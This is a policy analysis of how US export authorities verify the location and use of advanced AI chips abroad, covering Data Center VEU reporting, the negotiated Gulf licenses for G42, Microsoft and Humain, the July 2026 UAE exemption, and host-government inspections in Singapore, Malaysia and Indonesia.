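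Percentages also make the limits harder to check. To find out whether 70,000 chips in Malaysia are too many, BIS needs reliable counts for both Malaysia and the rest of the world. If the company still reports 100,000 chips at home that it has already scrapped, it gains room for another 7,000 in each country outside the allied group. An inspector in Malaysia could not detect this, because the false count is for data centers in another country.

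The formula might also have missed chips that the company leased from an unrelated firm, because it counted only chips that the company and its affiliates owned. The unrelated firm would still have needed its own permission to import the leased chips.

### What operators had to count, keep and report

Every February 1 and August 1, a validated operator had to report to BIS on the advanced chips at each facility, including those of its parents and subsidiaries. It had to list the numbers and types of chips it had bought, received approval to import, transferred and installed, as well as chips it had received but not yet installed and any that had failed or been lost, damaged, relocated or resold.

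The reporting requirement was carelessly drafted. Read literally, its list of facilities where operators had to report installed chips left out those in countries outside the allied group, which most need checking. BIS is very unlikely to have meant this, because the same section calls for a "complete" account and the next paragraph covers total computing power everywhere except Macau and D:5 countries. But a reluctant operator could have argued that the wording did not require it to report the chips at those facilities.

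BIS asked for quantities and types but did not mention serial numbers. An inspector who counted 10,000 H100s could therefore confirm the report without knowing whether they were the same 10,000 that arrived under the program, since some might have been borrowed temporarily from another site. The inspector could get the serial numbers from delivery papers, because operators had to keep all related records for five years and produce them on request, but requiring the numbers in the report would have been simpler.

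The operator's duties began before the chips arrived. It had to work with the seller to plan a secure shipment, choose vetted carriers, document who held the goods at each stage, protect them against theft and tampering, and inspect them on arrival. It had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. That may be soon enough to correct an inventory, but not to recover the goods, because a truckload of servers can cross several borders in a month. An operator that wanted to help the thieves could also wait until the last day to report.

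The operator also had to keep chips traceable when they left service, using wiping and disposal procedures that someone else could verify.

An outside assessor had to certify the operator's security each year against a US government standard for highly sensitive cloud services. The assessor had to be accredited under FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, and to have already certified a provider at FedRAMP's "high" level. BIS set these qualifications but did not specify who would select or pay the assessor.

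The security requirements included server rooms without windows and either guards patrolling at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and hardware and software to detect tampering. It had to vet anyone with unescorted access, and it could not hire people who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

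The operator had to keep logs of how customers used its systems and tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement. Honest companies would probably have reported their failures, at least small ones. A company diverting chips would have had no reason to, so BIS would have depended on finding a contradiction to detect the worst cases.

### Which false reports a second record would expose

An official can detect a false report by comparing it with a conflicting record held by someone other than the operator. The table applies this to the hypothetical data center, which was supposed to receive and keep 10,000 H100s.

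| What the operator falsely reports | What actually happened | Record that could contradict it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It received 9,000 chips | The seller delivered 10,000 | The seller's invoices and export filings | Exposed if BIS compares them |
| All 10,000 chips are in the building | It moved 2,000 to an unapproved site | Electricity bills, or a physical count | Sales records show nothing wrong |
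| 300 chips failed, and it destroyed them | It sold them | Warranty claims and disposal papers | Exposed only if someone asks for proof |
| A third of the chips are idle | A customer missing from the report is using them | Electricity bills and usage logs | Probably exposed if BIS obtains them |
| A local reseller uses 6,000 chips | The reseller rents them to a developer in Beijing | The reseller's own contracts | Probably not exposed |
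| Guards patrol at all hours | They go home at night | The yearly security assessment | Probably exposed within a year |

Deliveries are the easiest item to verify, because the seller knows how many chips it sent and usually has no reason to help the operator hide some of them. Under the October 2024 rule, sellers had to notify the operator in writing of what they shipped under the program, and companies that reexported goods to a validated data center had to report the quantities and values to BIS every six months. BIS could have detected an operator hiding 1,000 chips by comparing the reports, but it might not have done so, because its specialists were still searching shipping records by hand.

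The seller's records cannot show whether chips stayed in the data center after delivery. An invoice for 10,000 H100s is the same whether all of them are still there or 2,000 have been removed. Electricity use is better evidence, because the utility company measures it for its own purposes. Removing 2,000 H100s could cut power draw by up to 1.4 megawatts, a fifth of the 7 megawatts that all 10,000 draw at full load. The operator could blame the drop on weak demand, but it would then have to report fewer customers or less use, which would make the lie harder to keep consistent. BIS did not require electricity bills in either version of the program.

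An operator could hide a small diversion by reporting the missing chips as failed, because some chips do fail. Operators normally return failed chips to the seller if they are under warranty, so a missing claim is suspicious. BIS could also have compared failure rates among operators. If one operator lost 3 percent of its H100s in six months when others lost 1 percent, BIS would have had reason to visit. But the program never had enough operators for a useful comparison.

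The reseller is the hardest case because the operator may be telling the truth when it names the reseller, which signed the contract, as its customer. The reseller's files would show who uses the chips, but neither version of the program gave BIS direct authority over the reseller. BIS could have required operators to obtain their resellers' customer lists as a condition of approval, but it would then have received a second self-report, from a company it had never reviewed.

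Self-reporting therefore seems a reasonable way to establish how many chips an operator received, but a poor way to establish who ultimately uses them. A signed report also commits the operator to a specific number on a specific date. If the operator reports 10,000 chips and an inspector later finds 8,000, the inspector has a clear discrepancy to pursue. Punishing a false statement to BIS is also much easier than proving where the 2,000 missing chips went.

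### Objections from industry

Morrison Foerster notes that the chip industry and several US partners protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS abandoned it. Writing from an investor's point of view, Gayed (2026) objects in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that officials were rationing computing power among more than 120 countries, that they limited how much of its own equipment an American cloud company could use abroad, and that this pushed allied governments toward suppliers outside the United States.

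One argument for rationing is that if BIS cannot be sure what happens inside a foreign data center, it can at least limit how many chips are there. Officials can apply a cap by counting chips, without knowing what any customer does with them. But a cap of 70,000 chips per country would not have prevented anyone from smuggling 2,000 of them. It would mainly have kept the largest clusters, and therefore the training of the most advanced models, in the United States and allied countries. That is a reason to support the caps for anyone who considers it an important goal, but more inspectors would probably do more to prevent diversion.

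The complaint about American companies is more persuasive. A large American cloud provider has much to lose from helping smugglers, and US authorities can question its executives and search its headquarters. The requirement to keep half its computing power at home had little to do with diversion. BIS seems to have accepted part of this view by November 2026, when it exempted US-headquartered companies from the new license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, provided that sellers reported the shipments. American ownership offers less assurance against misuse through remote access, since an American cloud company can also have a reseller with customers in Beijing.

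Whether the caps would have driven governments to other suppliers depends on whether those suppliers could deliver comparable chips in large numbers. A government that needs a few hundred accelerators for a university has more alternatives than one that wants a cluster of 50,000. Even where governments had no real alternative, resentment of the caps could hinder inspections, because US inspectors depend on the host government's cooperation.

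The security requirements would also have been expensive, and easier for an established cloud company to meet than for a new local one. BIS partly allowed for this by accepting a "credible plan" in place of a track record. This helps genuine newcomers, but a company set up to divert chips can also hire a consultant to write a credible plan. Accepting plans therefore weakens one of the better safeguards in the 2007 program, whose first members BIS already knew from years of licensing.

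### Whether BIS approved any data center

BIS probably never approved a data center under either version. It publishes the names of validated end users in a supplement to the EAR, and in October 2024 it added a column showing the type of authorization. The list published with that change consisted of companies with the older status, such as Samsung and SK Hynix in China and GE in India. The program started the same day, so that list alone is weak evidence that BIS approved no data centers later.

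An operator that applied in October 2024 would have needed to assemble its security plans, persuade its government to negotiate with Washington and win the votes of four departments before BIS replaced the program in January 2025. Two days before companies had to comply with most of the new version, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Companies had until January 15, 2026, to comply with the rest, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The first half-yearly chip count after the announcement would have been due on August 1, 2025, but the scheme was dormant by then.

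In its summary of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and mentioned no approved data center that would lose its status. BIS did not say in the summary that it had approved none. But large projects in the Gulf went ahead under individually negotiated licenses instead, which suggests that neither BIS nor the operators considered the validated end-user program the practical route.

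### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS had replaced the October 2024 version of the program, and after the May 2025 decision it was not enforcing the replacement, but the text remained in the regulations. CustomsMobile still showed the guidelines, including their chip counts and windowless server rooms, in late August 2026. An operator in the UAE still needed licenses under the 2023 controls, so it might well have wanted validated status, but it would have had to apply under rules that BIS had publicly said it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during this period which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid.

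On November 19, 2026, BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the EAR, ending the uncertainty about the rule. It removed the universal and national authorizations, along with their caps, and the controls on AI models that had determined what validated operators could train. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a license exception for companies that make advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

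It is less certain whether the October 2024 version came back. BIS describes its action as rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule's regulatory changes. The original Data Center VEU came from an earlier rule, so undoing only the January 2025 changes would restore it. Gayed, however, lists the "Data Center VEU framework" among the provisions that BIS removed from section 748.15, the part of the EAR that governs validated end users, which would mean BIS abolished the program. His article is an investment newsletter, and elsewhere in it he writes more narrowly that BIS erased the program's "cap structure", which only the January 2025 version had. Abolition seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence for it is weak.

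Whether the 2024 rule is back in force matters more now than it would have in 2024. Under that rule, a data center could qualify anywhere outside Country Group D:5 where BIS required a license for the chips. Since November 19, 2026, that has included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If the 2024 rule is back in force, a Malaysian-owned operator could offer BIS its customer list, half-yearly reports and on-site reviews in exchange for license-free deliveries. If BIS abolished it, the operator's suppliers need ordinary licenses, and BIS will receive those reports only where the license conditions require them.

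## Negotiated licenses for the Gulf states, 2025 and 2026

After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it had no working general program for large data centers abroad, so buyers in the Gulf negotiated access to chips one deal at a time. The United States and the UAE agreed on a broad framework, and BIS then licensed individual companies on terms that it has mostly kept secret. In July 2026, BIS allowed the main buyers in the UAE to receive AI chips without a license, so it could no longer attach license terms to those purchases.

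### The May 2025 framework

President Trump was in Abu Dhabi two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. During his visit, the U.S. and UAE governments announced an agreement to cooperate on AI. Its first project was Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi with 200 megawatts planned for 2026, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is building it for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners (G42, 2025). The UAE also committed to matching investments in American data centers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

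*Trump's Middle East trip has helped strengthen AI deals in the region* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reported that the details of the Gulf agreements were still "under wraps" a week after the visit. The best-known figures come from *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Fortune, 2025), which cited people who described the talks while the deal could still change. They said the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. A fifth, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and the other 400,000 would go to American companies building data centers in the UAE.

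That split would have made verification easier, because US authorities can investigate American operators at home. But G42's share still far exceeded the computing power the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

### Licenses for Microsoft, G42 and Humain

Microsoft (2025) disclosed that, under licenses from the Biden administration, it had accumulated chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in the form of the much newer GB300.

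An A100 has a little under a third of the TPP of an H100, so the September licenses covered the equivalent of roughly 19,000 H100s if Microsoft used the EAR's measure. Microsoft did not publish its conversion, so an outsider can't work out how many GB300s should be in its buildings, which an inspector would need to know.

In October 2025, the United States approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, leaving G42 to wait, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely. Brad Smith, president of G42's partner Microsoft, credited G42 with "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with US law, as ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* reported.

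On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That limit was about a third of the yearly amount negotiators had discussed for G42 in May. Humain had spoken publicly of 600,000 chips over three years. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which describes these ambitions, estimates that the approved chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country.

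Deliveries were slow. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in December 2025. Advanced American chips arrived in the UAE in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* (2026). Just Security found that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by early July. If the May delivery was that batch, BIS had about two months to see how G42 handled chips under its license before lifting the license requirement, too short a time for even a half-yearly report to come due.

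### What is public about the conditions

Commerce made the G42 and Humain approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to keep monitoring compliance. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". BIS may only have been explaining terms already set, or Commerce may have announced the approvals before settling the terms. People familiar with the decision would not describe the security conditions to Hawkins, who reported the decision in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

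The secrecy is partly due to US export control law, which protects license applications and decisions from disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. This keeps trade secrets safe and may keep smugglers from learning what inspectors look for, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether "rigorous" is a fair description.

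More is known about Microsoft's terms, mostly from the company's own statements. It described the safeguards in its September 2025 licenses as "updated and stringent", without listing them. It has also described the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a private contract it made with G42 in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in the company. The two companies drafted the agreement in consultation with the US and UAE governments, and it binds them to meet or exceed US standards on physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and customer checks. Microsoft says it built a compliance system around the agreement using "auditing standards", but it does not name an auditor or publish any results.

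GIXtools' *US approves export of AI chips to UAE amid Microsoft-G42 partnership*, a repost of a news story, reports a much more specific condition in Microsoft's 2024 license, a ban on letting people from Country Group D:5 use the chips or enter the facility. If the report is right, the license was stricter than the general controls of the time, which depended on where a company had its headquarters and did not cover remote access. The condition would also have been concrete enough for an inspector to test, since a data center should be able to list everyone with a badge or a login.

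American companies on site could provide a further check. OpenAI is to be the main tenant and a co-operator of Stargate UAE's first phase, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE*. A tenant that pays for 10,000 chips will probably notice if 2,000 disappear, and has no reason to keep quiet. But OpenAI would have little reason or opportunity to count the chips that G42 keeps for other customers.

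In their public statements, Commerce, Microsoft and G42 do not mention a right for US inspectors to enter the buildings, although the licenses may well contain one. They also do not explain how often the companies report, or whether the reports include serial numbers, resellers' customers or failed chips. By contrast, the reporting schedule in the unenforced 2025 rule was public.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

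G42 has described its own controls at greater length. Licensed American chips are supposed to run in a secured part of its infrastructure, which it calls the Regulated Technology Environment.

In its November 2025 release, G42 (2025) described the environment as "approved under" the guidelines of Commerce and BIS. This could mean that BIS had examined and approved the system, or that G42 had built it to match BIS's published guidance. Commerce's statement the day before did not mention any such approval.

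G42 gave more detail in a release in late February 2026, which The National (2026) also covered. The environment includes limits on physical and remote access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and mechanisms for keeping regulated uses separate from others. G42 said these controls aligned with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. It did not name an assessor or claim the kind of outside certification that the 2025 version of Data Center VEU would have required.

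In the rest of the February release, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a system that would give continuous evidence of where the chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorized. It also planned to track computing use cryptographically and set up channels for dealing with regulators. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

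Some later accounts blur the difference between the Regulated Technology Environment and the additional monitoring. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes G42 as building the monitoring into its data centers in February. But according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department said after a meeting with the UAE on March 26, 2026, that the Regulated Technology Environment was "already operational" and that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the additional monitoring. The State Department's description fits G42's own wording better.

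Outsiders differ in how much of this they can check. Anyone can buy satellite images, which show buildings and construction progress but not the chips inside. A BIS officer with the seller's serial numbers could confirm which chips G42 has. A hired security team could try to break in, and CapEdge carried a report in 2024 that G42 had hired US defense contractors to do this. The report also described extensive monitoring inside G42's data centers, including for changes in computing use that might reveal a customer training a large AI model. Records from this monitoring could help BIS distinguish training from ordinary use without anyone reading the customer's data.

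But G42 holds those records, and it chose the contractors. Customers are also separated mostly by software settings and account permissions, which a visitor walking through the building can't see. To test that separation, an independent party would need administrator access and a full customer list, including the resellers' customers. G42 may have given US officials this access, but neither side has said so publicly.

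### The July 2026 rule

BIS ended the license requirement for selected buyers in the UAE on July 10, 2026. Moving the country into a group of close partners would have removed most of the requirement by itself, but BIS kept it in place and exempted particular recipients. The rule in the Federal Register covers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries

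The exemption for agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. MGX, a state-backed investment firm, still needs licenses, though BIS said it intended to review applications involving MGX favorably.

A shipment is exempt only if the company that receives the chips and "all end users" are approved. If G42 ran the hypothetical data center with 10,000 H100s, it could not lease the hall to a firm with a parent in Shanghai and hand over the passwords, because that firm would become an unapproved end user. But the EAR define an end user as someone who receives and ultimately uses the goods, and a developer in Beijing who rents the chips over the network never receives them. In July 2026, BIS still treated remote access as outside the EAR, so the "all end users" test probably did not cover the developer.

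The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts only until April 6, 2027. In its explanation, BIS wrote that they would have to apply for approval if they did not become "U.S. companies" by that date. The binding note is stricter because it ends the exemption automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS did not say what would make G42 a U.S. company. The condition also concerns ownership, so G42 could meet it without proving where its chips are or who uses them.

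Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, after BIS considers the applicant's compliance capabilities and record. Under Data Center VEU, four departments all had to agree, and they could demand a site visit first. The new procedure gives the Departments of Defense and Energy no formal role, and 30 days leaves little time for an inspection.

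Some limits still apply to everyone on the list. BIS specified that the new exemption does not override part 744 of the EAR, which requires licenses for sales to companies on the Entity List and for uses such as weapons of mass destruction. However, BIS lifted some of part 744's missile-related restrictions for the UAE. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises that sellers must still check the parties, the end use and sanctions, and keep records. Sending the chips on to China still requires a license.

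### What remains without a license

The end of the license requirement affects chips already in the UAE as well as new ones. The EAR generally release a buyer from the conditions of an earlier license once the buyer could receive the same goods without one. This supports Just Security's argument that limits on Chinese remote access disappeared in July, because BIS had imposed them through the licenses. The table compares G42's position before and after the requirement ended.

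| Means of verification | Under the November 2025 approval | From July 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved quantity | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | None |
| Reports to BIS | A condition of the approval, with secret contents | No published duty to report regularly |
| Seller's records | BIS could compare them with the approval and G42's reports | BIS can compare them with the records G42 keeps |
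| Visit by a US officer | The officer could test the license conditions | Still possible, but with less to test |
| Transfer to another company | Subject to the license | Allowed without a license only if the recipient is on the list |
| Screening of remote customers | Probably a license condition | Up to G42, apart from part 744, until the November 2026 rule |
| American tenants and partners | They see the systems they use | No change |

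Sellers' records and export declarations probably become the best evidence, because they come from outside G42, but they cover only deliveries.

BIS emphasized its resident export control officer in the UAE. Having an officer there helps because visits do not have to wait for a flight from Washington. But officers abroad averaged less than two working days per check in 2025, and checking G42's first 35,000 chips could take longer. If Nvidia delivered them in racks of 72, they would fill about 486 racks, and reading the serial numbers at five minutes per rack would take around 40 hours, or five working days.

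The officer also has a less clear standard to check the racks against, because BIS left the address column for G42 and Core42 blank in the published list. The rule therefore does not tie the chips to an approved building, and G42 could move 250 servers to another of its UAE sites without breaking it. An officer who found the servers missing would have to trace them to the new address before knowing whether anything was wrong.

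The war with Iran makes visits even harder. Iranian drones and missiles have struck data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026, according to Just Security. Strikes endanger inspectors. They also let a dishonest operator plausibly claim that missing chips were destroyed, and an officer might have to identify the wreckage to disprove it.

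BIS can still remove a company from the list or let G42's exemption expire. That may deter G42 more than an inspection would, because G42 has a five-gigawatt campus to fill and will need new chips for years. But BIS has to learn of a violation to use this power well, and when it gave up the licenses, it also gave up its most regular source of information.

### Trust before proof

Defenders of the July rule rely mainly on the UAE's conduct as an ally. Al Otaiba called the country "one of the most steadfast US allies" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026). According to an essay on the UAE Embassy's website, countries build trust "transaction by transaction, agreement by agreement, year by year". BIS cited the military partnership, Emirati investment and the UAE's promise to guard sensitive American technology against diversion and misuse.

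Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's Core42, said in February that trust and verification must be "engineered directly into the compute layer". After the July rule, he argued that the change would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

G42 is a large company with a known owner and American partners, so it has much to lose if a diversion is exposed. This is a sensible argument, and it is stronger for the eight American companies. Licensing every purchase by Microsoft to catch a smuggler elsewhere would be a poor use of BIS's staff.

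Critics doubt that G42 has earned the same treatment. It used to hold stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Just Security argues that the UAE "appears to have made no new security commitments" in exchange for the July rule and that Washington now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver" in the Gulf. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had warned earlier that without effective governance the Gulf deals could spread American AI "in name only".

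The loss of legal authority is only partial, since the chips remain subject to the EAR, but the loss of visibility is much harder to dispute. In March 2026, the State Department still spoke of access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". Less than four months later, BIS removed the license requirement without publishing an audit, an inspection result or even the number of chips G42 had received. BIS may have had good evidence in private, but most of the reasons it gave were about the UAE's value as a partner, which does not show whether G42's customer records are accurate.

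Some critics think money influenced the decision. The UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that this decision and later ones raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme, but they had not proved it. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The financial ties make it harder to treat the approval as evidence that G42 passed a demanding review.

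G42 executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, to secure access to chips after April 2027, according to The Next Web. A sale could bring some of G42's contracts and customer records within reach of a US subpoena, though it would not put an inspector in the data center. How much it would help with verification depends on whether the American owners control those records or only hold shares.

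## Host-government inspections in Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbors, 2025 and 2026

BIS could attach terms to export licenses for the Gulf, at least until July 2026. It had no such licenses for most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia until November 2026, so checks on AI chips there depended heavily on the host governments. Police and customs officers in those countries have powers that US officers lack, but they use them to enforce their own countries' laws, and a sale that breaks US export rules is not automatically a crime in Singapore or Malaysia.

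### What a US officer cannot do

International law does not let a government exercise police powers on another country's territory without consent, a principle the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case in 1927. The EAR still apply to an H100 in a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, but they don't give a US export control officer the right to enter the building. The host government has to allow the visit, and the company has to let the officer in. If either refuses, BIS won't know what is inside, though it can still punish the company from Washington, for example by putting it on the Unverified List.

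On June 24, 2025, BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, but the company denies wrongdoing. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes the check as "voluntary". On the same day, Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive, and impounded her passport under the Criminal Procedure Code, which BIS officers had no power to do.

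Other host authorities in the region have gone further. Malaysian customs officers have seized servers, Indonesian police have searched a company's premises, and Singapore has charged people and companies in court. Singapore also barred Huang from returning after concluding that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information about her role.

However, a host government's powers stop at its own border. The servers in the Megaspeed investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and declarations made in Singapore could not show police whether they had gone on to another country. In July 2025, police and prosecutors asked US authorities to help get cooperation from Supermicro, the American server maker, and police repeated the request several times from September. The Ministry of Home Affairs complained that police had received "limited information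 or assistance" by November 2026.

This failure is odd because US authorities should be able to get an American seller's records more easily than any other evidence. They may have been protecting their own investigation, which began in 2024, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed from the June 2025 check. Its own investigation was four months old by then, so the two governments had been investigating the same company separately.

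### Singapore's laws against false statements

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act regulates trade in arms and in civilian goods with military uses. But the government does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", and it puts the US chip controls in that category. It only expects companies to take those controls into account.

The US license requirement is not part of Singapore law, so Singapore's police look for dishonesty instead. In the Megaspeed case, they suspected false declarations in connection with the purchase of servers. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore also charged four other people and four other companies with offenses that included fraud by false representation. That fraud offense carries up to 20 years in prison, and it would seem to cover a buyer who tells an American supplier that servers are for its own data center when they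 are for a customer in Shenzhen. This makes the supplier's routine question about the end user more useful, because a false answer may be a crime in Singapore.

A smuggler who told everyone the truth might escape these charges, but the supplier would probably refuse to sell. Remote access is a larger gap in enforcement, because a Singapore company could truthfully describe itself as a cloud provider, keep every server in place and rent the chips to a developer in Beijing. Unless the company had promised not to do this, police might have no false statement to investigate.

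The ministry's account of its investigation is unusually detailed about dates, legal provisions and requests for help, but it doesn't give the number of servers. An outsider therefore can't tell how many the police were looking for or how many they traced.

Straits Times journalist Wong (2026) reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24, 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls," though he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. The prime minister added that Singapore and the US were trying to work out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", and noted that Singapore lacks full information about where the chips end up. If the mechanism gives US officers reliable entry, it could matter more than another prosecution, but he did not explain how it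 would work.

### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to take US AI chips out of the country. The government added the requirement to its controls on strategic goods after pressure from Washington and allegations of smuggling. Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips, and data centers do not have to disclose their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

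The permit requirement makes an undeclared departure an offense under Malaysian law, so customs officers can stop a shipment without a US request and without working out whether BIS would have licensed it. If the hypothetical data center were in Malaysia, trucking 250 of its servers across the border without a permit would now break Malaysian law as well as the EAR. Leasing the hall to a firm with a Shanghai parent or renting 6,000 chips to a developer in Beijing would not require this permit, because no hardware would leave the country.

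In principle, Malaysia could also estimate how many chips should still be in the country by subtracting permitted exports from imports. But the estimate would be accurate only if the customs forms were. On October 15, 2026, customs officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 30 servers containing advanced AI chips. The shipper had declared the servers as electronic components. They were being shipped from one Asian country to another, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026).

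Customs valued the chips at 49.5 million ringgit (about US$12 million) and suspected a network behind at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit (roughly US$25 million) in total. That total is about 1 percent of the value of the servers in the US smuggling charges of March 2026. The seizure is good evidence that customs officers enforce the permit rule, but much weaker evidence about Malaysian data centers, because these servers were only passing through the airport.

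Malaysian officials do visit data centers. On November 10, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry clarified that "verification visits" to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were part of regular monitoring and did not mean it had cleared the company. The correction was sensible, because officials learn little about a tenant from a routine visit unless they check its machines and contracts. Teoh mentions no results from these visits.

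Because operators had no duty to disclose end users, the visitors may have had no customer list to inspect. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, so it could know more about some operators' customers than the Malaysian government does. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

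The government also has a lot to lose from a harsh finding, so even an honest inspector might hesitate to report that a large tenant's servers were missing. Data centers accounted for 43.9 percent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned sites had stalled by mid-November, and one said no lender would lend to a company under US investigation.

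On November 19, Deputy Trade Minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips had left the country and whether the shipments complied with local law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Data center operators were responsible for complying with US rules. Malaysia therefore investigates breaches of its own permit rule but leaves BIS to check whether operators kept their commitments to the US government.

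### Indonesia and Thailand

Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the request of the FBI, which was tracing Nvidia chips. They found server racks but no chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The racks looked as if nobody had unpacked them, which suggested that no one had installed chips there.

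The account comes from one anonymous senior official. A police general declined to discuss how many chips might have gone through Indonesia or whether FBI agents were there, and the head of the criminal investigation department did not reply. Soeriaatmadja also does not make clear where the racks were. The subsidiary used another company's office in Jakarta and rented space at a data center about 45 kilometers away, and unused racks in an office would mean less than unused racks in a hall rented for thousands of chips.

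Sources also differ on who searched the office. According to the headline of Yunizar (2026), *Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia*, the national police and the FBI searched it together. Soeriaatmadja writes that Indonesian officers searched it at the FBI's request.

There will soon be more to inspect in Indonesia, where developers plan a 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam. It could receive up to 170,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times as many as the hypothetical data center would hold.

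In November 2026, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that the country did not want to be a transshipment hub for goods going to China and would scrutinize data centers more closely, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang 2026). Thailand has not offered a record of inspections.

### Escorted, joint and host-run inspections

During an inspection, host officials may just escort a US officer, carry out a joint visit using their own legal powers, or inspect the site themselves and send the result to the US government.

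| | US visit with host escorts | Joint visit | Host inspection with the result passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever host law allows, with a US officer present to compare it with US records | Whatever host law allows, but the inspectors may lack the seller's serial numbers |
| Speed | Depends on the host's consent, the officer's travel and an appointment with the company | Slowest to arrange, but host officers can act immediately on what they find | Potentially quickest to start, but sharing evidence can take months |
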